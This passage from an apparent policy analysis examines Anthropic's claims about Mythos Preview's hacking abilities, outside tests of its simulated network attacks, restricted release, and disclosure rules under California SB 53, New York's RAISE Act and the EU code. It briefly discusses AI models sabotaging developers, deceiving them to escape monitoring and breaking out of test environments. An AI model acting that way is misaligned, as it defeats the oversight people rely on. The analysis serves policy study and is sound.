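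Khlaaf was right that the false-alarm rate was missing, though it matters more for the model's benefits than for its dangers. A defender has to read every report, so enough false alarms can cancel out the help. But an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, so even a very high false-alarm rate would not have made the 181 working Firefox exploits less worrying.

The figure arrived six weeks later, in a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those severe ones and found that 1,587, or 90.6%, were real. That false-alarm rate is low enough to dismiss the worry that the model mostly produced noise. Its severity ratings were less accurate. The reviewers confirmed only 1,094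 of the flaws as high or critical and downgraded 31% of the real ones, while the April sample had suggested 11% at most.

By November 2, the total on Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which also covers its other models, had grown to 37,966 candidates. The outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of them (6,376), starting with the severe ones, and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. If every unreviewed candidate were false, the overall share of real flaws would be about 16%, and if every one were real, it would be 99%. Neither extreme is likely, but reviewing a random sample of just 400 unreviewed candidates would be enough to estimate the true figure to within about five percentage points. The 94.2% rate also rests on a generous definition, because it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, have decided not to fix, according to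 Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

Once Anthropic had published a list of individual findings, outsiders could compare it with other records. Garrity (2026) made this comparison for the security company VulnCheck about five months after the launch, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The list showed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity also doubted the true-positive rate because Anthropic had marked more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed. That inference is weak, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone else has already reported the flaw or when an edit gives the entry a new fingerprint. But Garrity was right to point out the mismatched totals, and in November Anthropic lowered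 three of its totals after finding duplicates among its own reports.

Results varied widely among users. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) gives a false-alarm rate of about 30% at Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos Preview alongside two other models. That rate fell as the company adapted the models to its own systems. The maintainer of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, got five reports that yielded one minor flaw. Results depend on the software and on how people set up the model, and a single headline rate hides this variation.

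The May update also shows why readers need more than the quotations a developer chooses. Anthropic cited the security company XBOW, which had called the model a "significant step up" in finding web exploits. Axios reported that XBOW also found the model was less powerful at validating exploits and sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

### What the UK AI Security Institute tested

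The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, so its results do not depend on Anthropic's figures. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

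The next best model on this test was the predecessor, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and finished ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This answers one possible objection to Anthropic's own comparison, that a company can make a new model look dramatic by comparing it only with a weak predecessor.

The conditions favored the attacker. The simulated network lacked active defenders and common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model network access and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but said it could not tell whether well-defended systems were at risk. With only ten attempts, the three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

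In April the model failed a second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the test showed little about its skill with the equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished that simulation a month later in three of ten attempts, and the company network simulation in six. The institute, an outside body with no product to sell, had therefore confirmed that the ability was real, but it had not tried to measure how much worse off the world would be if everyone had the model.

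### What attackers could do without it

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a security company with a competing system, argued that much of the ability was already available. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight spotted one of the flagship flaws. On a subtler flaw, one model recovered the whole line of reasoning, but several others failed badly.

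The experiment supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The models received the right piece of code, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a large program. The models also tended to report flaws in sound code. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed six of them a corrected version of the flagship code three times each, and only one recognized all three times that the flaw was gone. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, a reply from another security company, reports that available models could not reliably find a flaw that Mythos Preview had found, even when they saw only the function containing it. They succeeded once they had a precise description of how the flaw worked.

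Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Fort did not test that ability from start to finish and accepted that the most inventive part of exploit-building might set Mythos Preview apart. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, thought smaller models could perhaps match its results, but only with more skill, better tools and careful instructions. If so, the model increased the danger from non-experts more than the danger from experts, and outsiders would need to know how many non-experts want to carry out attacks.

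Marginal risk also changes with time. Anthropic's staff expected similar abilities to be widely available in six to 18 months, according to a security executive quoted by Nolan. The gap in finding flaws closed sooner. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, rated GPT-5.5 level with Mythos by May, although the newer version of Mythos Preview still beat GPT-5.5 in the British attack simulations. A restriction that was worthwhile in April could have stopped being worthwhile by the summer without any change in the model itself.

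### The value of a head start and the defenders left out

Anthropic wanted defenders to have such abilities before attackers did, but didn't claim it could keep them from attackers forever. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of decision as a game in which an AI company chooses when each side gets a new model. For every flaw, the defender has to detect it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install the patch. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from the patch once it ships.

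Because the defender's path is longer, giving both sides the same better model does not help the defender and can hurt. Withholding the model from everyone leaves both sides with the old one. Early access for defenders helps because they have the new model while attackers still have the old one. The company then weighs that gain against the drawbacks of delaying general release. Landolt and colleagues found that early access came out best across the whole range of values they tried. But they got those values from a panel of language models and assumed that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got. Their result supports the general form of Project Glasswing better than it supports any particular length of early access or list of partners.

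A head start helps only to the extent that software maintainers use it to fix flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Volunteer maintainers were much slower. By May 22 they had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. By November maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, or about 12%.

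The slow repairs also affect how much benefit was forgone. Some security experts told Nolan that the world would be safer if every defender could use the model. If patching is the bottleneck, giving the model to thousands more people would mostly have produced more unread reports for volunteers. But companies can patch their own code quickly. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker, publicly available model. The organizations that missed out on the most were probably those that own important software and have staff to repair it, but were not among the 50 or so chosen.

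Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* suggests that those without access might include makers of medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. The partners with access mostly produce widely used software, where the model is likely to work best unaided. An attacker who knows hospital equipment could supply the expertise the model lacks, while the equipment's maker cannot use the model at all. The essay proposes funded access for outside researchers and a duty to disclose aggregate performance figures, which would have filled the gap Khlaaf identified without exposing any flaws.

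### From restriction to general release

In its May update, Anthropic said it was still holding the model back because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos use the same underlying model. The public version automatically passes risky requests about hacking, biology and some other subjects to a weaker model. An Anthropic manager admitted that this would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work.

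This was a milder alternative to the April restriction, and its merits depend almost entirely on how well the safeguards work. The manager told Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company released the model because it felt more confident in the safeguards. Anthropic described breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, in its technical documentation. To weigh that claim, outsiders would want to know how many people tried to break the safeguards, how skilled they were, how long they had and how often they succeeded, and what share of legitimate requests the safeguards diverted. They would also want the same figures for May 22, to see what had improved so quickly.

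Fortune noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with the view that the April warning had been marketing, since the company was selling a version of the model two months later. The sale is weaker evidence for that view than it looks, because Anthropic had written in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and that it would try these safeguards on a less dangerous model first. But it had not published the test result that would allow a release. If it had, nobody would have had to guess in June whether the safeguards or the sales plan had determined the date.

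A short restriction in April looks justified on the published evidence, because the jump in exploit-building was large, the strongest available alternatives were well behind, and some partners made real use of the time. It is much harder to say whether two months was the right length or 50 organizations was the right number.

### Marketing and the shortage of computing power

Some analysts thought the limited release was about publicity from the start. It brought attention and close working relationships with some of the world's largest software buyers. The $100 million in credits is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because credits cost a company less than their list price and introduce customers to a product they may later pay for. Opinion shifted as the data came in. In April the essay on Schneier's site treated holding the model back as evidence of seriousness. After the May update,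 Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that the company was still asking people to trust it.

A less obvious explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this suspicion grew as the company's existing services became unreliable. Anthropic responded that safety was its only motive.

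The public record cannot show whether the company restricted its large new model because it was short of computing power or because it was worried about hackers. Either reason would explain a restriction in April and a release in June, when more machines became available or the safeguards were ready. Dated internal documents could show which reason applied: forecasts of computing capacity from before April 7, any earlier plan for a general launch, and the conditions for release that executives discussed at the time. If the company had planned a public launch until the hacking tests came back, the safety explanation would be very strong. If it had already decided on a limited launch before those tests, the safety reason would look like a pretext, even though the tests later showed the danger to be real.

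### OpenAI's restricted model

OpenAI restricted a model on similar grounds in the same month. Nolan reported on April 10 that the company was preparing a cybersecurity system for a small group of partners to give defenders a head start. Schneier on Security then introduced the news with "Not to be outdone" and wrote that OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for the general public.

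The second restriction is some evidence that the first was justified, because two companies with access to their own test results reached the same conclusion. But Anthropic's announcement had just drawn enormous attention, so a rival had a reason to make a similar one whether or not its model was comparably dangerous. If the second model really was as capable as the first, its existence also weakens the case for both restrictions, because each company was withholding something that another company already had and others might soon have.

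OpenAI's most useful disclosure would be a comparison of the restricted model with its ordinary one. According to The Decoder, Simon Willison noted that the standard GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws. If the restricted model was only slightly better at this, restricting it prevented little harm. Anthropic supplied such a comparison for its own model on the first day, and the British institute then tested that model against several others.

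### What a leadership claim would have to disclose

In the April announcement, Anthropic also argued that because AI models had become so good at hacking, the United States and its allies needed to keep a "decisive lead" over other countries in AI. Weighing such a claim requires a different calculation from weighing a restriction, because the leader is asking to go faster.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 3% if a careful company leads and 5% if its rival does. If racing only raises the careful company's chance of leading from 40% to 60%, the overall chance of disaster falls from 4.2% to 3.8%. But if racing also makes both companies cut testing short, which adds half a percentage point to the risk whichever one leads, the overall chance is 4.3%, higher than if they had not raced. A company that says racing reduces the danger should therefore disclose how far ahead it is, what it does with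 its lead that a rival would not, and what would make it slow down.

The size of a lead is best stated in time by someone other than the leader. The British institute's estimates show how quickly the same technical advantage can lose value. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the hacking abilities of the best models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. A company with a model twice as capable as its rival's would be eight months ahead on the first estimate and less than five on the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend.

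A lead in AI development makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. Anthropic used some of its lead this way when it waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and selling a protected version to the public, and defenders used part of that time for repairs. A fuller account would give the shares of staff and computing power that went to safety work and to training the next model during those weeks. Without both figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company slowed its research or only delayed one product.

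The conditions under which a company would slow down are the hardest information to get from it, and the argument for leading most often fails on them. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety". A kinder reading is that a company whose rivals are close behind gains little by pausing alone. But if a company wants to lead because a leader has room to be careful, it will never become careful if it always finds its rivals too close. It could make its claim checkable by committing in advance, for example, to delay its next model by three months if an outside body finds it at least six months ahead and a specified safety test has failed.

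## What developers must disclose and what they do disclose

Anthropic published most of its evidence about Mythos Preview by choice. Rules in California and the European Union already required frontier developers to disclose some facts about their models, and a New York law will do the same from January 1, 2027. All three mainly require developers to explain why a model is safe enough to release. They require much less disclosure from a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release, and almost none from one that claims the world is safer if it stays ahead.

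### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as covered companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

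A large developer must publish a safety framework, which is its policy for assessing severe risks and responding when they reach set thresholds. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow its framework, review it every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

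Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller companies have to report little more than the release date, the languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Developers must also report two kinds of information to the state instead of the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

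SB 53 gives developers a lot of freedom over how much they disclose. An earlier version, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required large developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire auditors every year from 2030. Lawmakers removed both requirements. The final law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic and to summarize its results. A summary can leave out how many times the developer ran a test, which older model it used for comparison and how often the test gave a wrong answer.

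### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, often word for word. Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed this because developers would otherwise face rules that differ from state to state. But the act is stricter in some places. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, which restores part of what California's lawmakers took out. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. They also need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

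New York also requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership, which California does not. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. This gives the state some information about who gains from a developer's decisions. However, a publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more, and many such companies have none, although other laws require listed companies to disclose many of their large shareholders.

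### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to a wider group of companies. Its duties for the most capable models presumptively apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The article gives little detail on what developers must write down.

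Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) published in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Meta did not sign. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, that Meta must still obey the act but has to show its compliance another way, and may get more requests for information. The duties began in August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, and models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

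The main document under the code is the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It requires far more than an American transparency report does. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, state what would undermine that justification and describe how it decided to proceed. The developer must also include all test results that bear on the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, compare the scores with human performance where possible, and estimate the risks with and without safeguards.

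The developer must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents a company from showing only its best examples, but five samples can miss dangerous behavior. They have a 41% chance of including at least one dangerous run if the model behaves dangerously in 10% of runs, and only a 5% chance if it does so in 1%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 300 would raise the chance of seeing the rarer behavior to 95%.

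The public sees much less of this. Signatories publish a shortened version of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The European system therefore depends on officials having time to read what they receive. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the AI Office had skilled staff but too few of them. They recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

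| Rule | Who owes it | What they owe | To whom | When | Must it cover benefits or alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | Public | At all times, with a yearly review and changes justified within 30 days | No |
| SB 53 | All frontier developers, with more from large ones | Transparency report | Public | By the time of release | No |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No |
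| SB 53 | All frontier developers | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| RAISE, from 2027 | As under SB 53 | The same four documents, with a more detailed framework | Public, or an office in the Department of Financial Services | As under SB 53, but 72 hours for most incidents | No |
| RAISE, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Ownership statement | The same office | Every two years and after material changes | No |
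| EU Code | Signatories | Safety framework | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Final two weeks before release, and sent within five business days | No |
| EU Code | Signatories | Model Report | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | Benefits no, alternatives only indirectly |
| EU Code | Signatories | Incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |

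Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with those of California and New York, though the Illinois law adds a duty to hire auditors. The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals before Congress, all of which would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see unreleased models. The revised FRONTIER Act would not include binding federal safety standards.

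### How far the duties reach each kind of claim

These rules all work best on assurance claims. A developer that releases a model must show some of its evidence, and in Europe it must show officials nearly its whole case. A Model Report covers the feared harm, the test results, the human baseline and the effect of the safeguards, which is much of what an outsider needs to judge a release.

SB 53 and the European code differ in how they treat marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI model that includes chatbots. A developer can therefore discount information found in a library, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot. This rule stops companies from using one another's dangerous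 releases to excuse their own, but it also means that their risk assessments need not show how much risk a new model adds to that of existing models. The European code comes closer to addressing this. It lists studies of other models on the market as one way to gather evidence, and it reduces several duties for models no more capable than one already judged acceptable.

None of the rules requires developers to describe a model's benefits. This omission does little harm for assurance claims, because a company selling a model will advertise its benefits anyway. It matters much more for danger claims, because a company withholding a model does not have that incentive to tell people what they are missing.

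A developer that keeps a model to itself, as OpenAI at first did with the full GPT-2, owes no transparency report in California or New York, because that duty begins only when it makes the model available to others for use. The European Model Report is also tied to release. Its central part is titled "Reasons for proceeding", and the code does not require developers to explain why they withhold a model.

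SB 53 partly covers restricted releases such as that of Mythos Preview. About 50 organizations used that model to repair software, which seems to count as a release because the law's exception applies only to access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The resulting report must list general restrictions on the model's use but need not give reasons for them. It is also unclear whether the report must assess the danger Anthropic cited. Under SB 53, a cyberattack is a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and a single incident could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A thousand criminals who each used a model to steal $5 million would do $5 billion in damage without meeting either condition.

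The European code handles this case better. It covers the risk that a model will make large attacks easier to carry out, and it lists limiting access to approved users as a possible safeguard. A signatory must describe every safeguard it uses, along with its limitations, and explain how each one is "appropriate", which the code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. Read literally, the code requires a developer to explain why nothing milder than its restriction would be enough. But the developer can discuss only risk and leave out how the restriction harms the people who lose access. Signatories must also keep records of their key decisions about risk and give them to the AI Office on request, a requirement that comes closer than any of the other rules to exposing a pretext.

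Claims about who is ahead receive the least attention in the code. The Model Report must state whether outside parties, including governments, influenced the decision to proceed, and outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. The European safety framework must estimate when the developer will have a model at a higher risk level than any it has now. Officials who hold these documents from several companies could work out roughly who is ahead and by how much, and they would have less reason than the companies to exaggerate the lead. But the code does not require them to make or publish such a comparison.

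The American laws require a company that weakens its framework to publish its justification within 30 days. This applies when the justification is that rivals are close behind, as Anthropic has argued about its own promises. The laws do not require the company to show how close those rivals are or how it would have used a longer lead.

Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including those that exaggerate either danger or safety. But a company can comply with the ban without producing any evidence.

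Lawmakers could require a developer that uses a finished frontier model internally to say, in its regular summary to the state, whether it intends to release the model and, if not, why. The developer would then gain nothing by keeping quiet in public, and officials could compare its dated reasons with later ones. This would be better than requiring a report only when a developer cites catastrophic risk as its reason for withholding a model. A developer could avoid that report by giving no reason or by blaming a shortage of computing power, and the public would lose warnings that are sometimes correct.

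### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 deliberately focuses on disclosure, an approach that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summed it up as "trust but verify". In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a long guide to carrying it out, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by a team of thirteen led by Scott Singer. *Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work because AI changes so quickly, while lawmakers who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

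SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for those precautions. Public bodies then check what the companies say. Ziosi and colleagues think this approach combines flexibility with independent accountability. They say the law's success depends on choices California is still making, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

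There is a good case for starting with disclosure duties. They are less burdensome than licensing, and the information they produce is useful whether the risks turn out to be large or small. But the evidence they collect is lopsided. Lawmakers considering stricter rules will hear claims that future models are too dangerous for developers to handle alone, and these claims often concern unreleased models. Reports written at release will show some dangerous abilities, but they will arrive late and leave out models that a company decides not to release.

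The arrangement also provides less checking than its name implies. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law's text mostly supports this prediction. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law's main provisions on frameworks and risk summaries do not require anyone to test whether those documents are accurate. The public will wait some time for even an overview of incidents, since California's first annual report, with the companies' names removed, is not due until January 2027 and New York's is not due until January 2028.

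California moved to strengthen the checks in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors and ordered experts to recommend further changes. One idea in the order was to have an independent body verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). This suggests that SB 53 does not already provide for such verification.

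Singer's group shows how few people are qualified to check company claims. By the time the guide appeared, one of its writers worked at Anthropic, another worked at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and a member of its advisory group had moved to OpenAI. The guide lists all these moves and notes that these people contributed while in their earlier jobs. A state that needs experts to verify company claims will often be hiring from the same small group as the companies, though these moves are not evidence of bias.

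### Models used only inside the company

A developer's staff may have an unreleased model write code, run experiments or help train the next one. This can create risks even if the model is never released, for instance if it escapes the company's control or an insider steals it. Internal use also affects claims about who leads in AI, because a company may be further ahead than people can tell from its products.

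SB 53 was unusual in covering the internal use of models. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The summaries the company sends to the Office of Emergency Services should then show what it found. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them.

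The duty has other weaknesses. The company must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, so a company whose framework commits it to few assessments will send few summaries. It doesn't have to send one before it begins using a model internally. Three months between summaries is also a long time at the current pace of development. At the rate the British AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the hacking abilities of the best models grow by more than half in that time.

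In Europe the gap comes partly from definitions. The AI Act's duties cover risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. But its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Kodama and Chen quote, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model used by its own researchers falls outside the act. Companies that sign the code take on broader duties. They promise to assess risk throughout a model's life, and their Model Reports must describe how they have used the model internally. But the AI Office receives that description only around the time of release.

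Incident reports could fill part of the gap because they do not depend on a model's release, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that gets out of a test environment and breaks into another company's computers may meet none of these conditions.

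In his order, Newsom mentioned an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and sought to add such loss-of-control incidents to the definition. The European code already requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one is hurt.

The experts' recommendations followed on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so that checks would no longer begin only at release. They also propose wider incident reporting, more openness about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and possible state caps on such work.

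These proposals would do more to check claims about danger and leadership than anything now in force. An independent tester who sees a model during training can confirm or reject a warning about it before the company decides what to do. If developers had to report how much of their research their models carry out, officials could also judge whether a company that says it must lead is using its lead for caution or for speed. The recommendations are not yet law, however, and companies will be less willing to share bad news with officials who can cap their research because of it. This makes independent access more important than self-reporting.

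### Anthropic's risk reports

Some developers disclose more than the law requires. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, meaning that the model might act against the company's interests and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, based on the model's apparent lack of harmful goals, the limits of its abilities and the company's monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

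These reports are better than bare test results because they explain how the results relate to the feared harm and the safeguards, so a critic can challenge a specific step in the argument. If the company argues that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, for instance, an outsider can ask how often the monitoring missed misbehavior in trials. The pilot also covered the model's use inside Anthropic. Under SB 53, the public gets only the framework's general policy on that subject.

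But the pilot report is a lengthy assurance claim that does not weigh benefits against risks. It does not estimate what users gain from the model or what they would lose under a narrower release. A very low risk of catastrophe could be well worth taking for a cure for a common disease but not for a slightly better programming assistant. Readers have to estimate the benefits themselves to judge whether Anthropic made the right decision. Because the reports are voluntary, the company can also change their contents or stop publishing them when the news is bad, though it would have to justify the change if its promise to publish them is part of its legally required framework.

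### How developers score on disclosure

The quality of safety frameworks matters more now that California can fine a company for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

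Standards from older industries may be too strict for a young industry with few accidents to learn from, but that does not excuse some of the gaps. The companies generally failed to quantify how much risk they would accept, or to name a level of capability at which they would pause development. A company could name such a level without accident statistics, and unless it does, nobody can check its leader's promise to slow down when necessary. SB 53 may discourage companies from filling this gap, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one and a company can now be fined for breaking it.

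Voluntary commitments have a similar record. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

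A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The company may still protect its models, and it has good reason not to reveal its defenses to thieves. But when a company's promise comes with no duty to report, outsiders can't tell whether the company is careful or careless. A regulator could use confidential reports to find out.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the average score had fallen to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had also changed the questions and added companies, including xAI and two Chinese developers,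 Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall may not be due only to growing secrecy. But the gap between companies in the same year shows that much more disclosure is commercially possible, at least for a company like IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses and is not racing to build the most capable model.

Companies revealed the least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release, including who uses their models and what effects the models have. OpenAI withheld training details for GPT-4. Outsiders would need the information on use to estimate a model's benefits, and so what would be lost by restricting it. Companies could publish much of this information as totals, such as the number of users in each occupation or country, without helping an attacker or revealing how the model works.

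## Checking evidence that must stay secret

Companies could safely publish totals such as user numbers, but publishing some of the evidence behind a safety claim would do harm. A developer that withholds evidence for this reason is making a second safety claim, that disclosure is dangerous, and this claim can also be a pretext. Outsiders have to judge whether the secrecy is justified and then find a way to check evidence that most of them will never see.

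### Reasons to withhold evidence

Some evidence contains trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, accepts that the dates of a training run and the computing power it uses could show competitors what a model costs and when it will be released. Belfield also mentions an allegation that openness about training data would reveal copyrighted works and give their owners evidence for lawsuits. A legal guide on Mondaq warns companies about both risks. A company worried about either can call its data commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell from that label whether it fears competitors or lawsuits.

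Companies may also keep evidence secret for security reasons, since describing their defenses against theft may help a thief. But a company with weak defenses has even more reason to keep quiet. Some information is also hard to hide. Belfield points out that the largest computing clusters are increasingly easy to identify, partly because satellite images can show their power supply, so withholding their locations does little to protect them.

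Developers have the strongest case for withholding details that would directly help an attacker, such as the design of a pathogen or an unpatched software flaw. But they can also use this reason to withhold harmless facts stored in the same file, such as how often the model raised false alarms.

### What the "security by obscurity" debate teaches

Computer security experts have argued for decades about when secrecy protects a system. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, proposed that a code should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. The code's users still need secret keys, but a stolen key is far easier to replace than a whole system. Relying on attackers not to know the design is called "security by obscurity" and is now unpopular.

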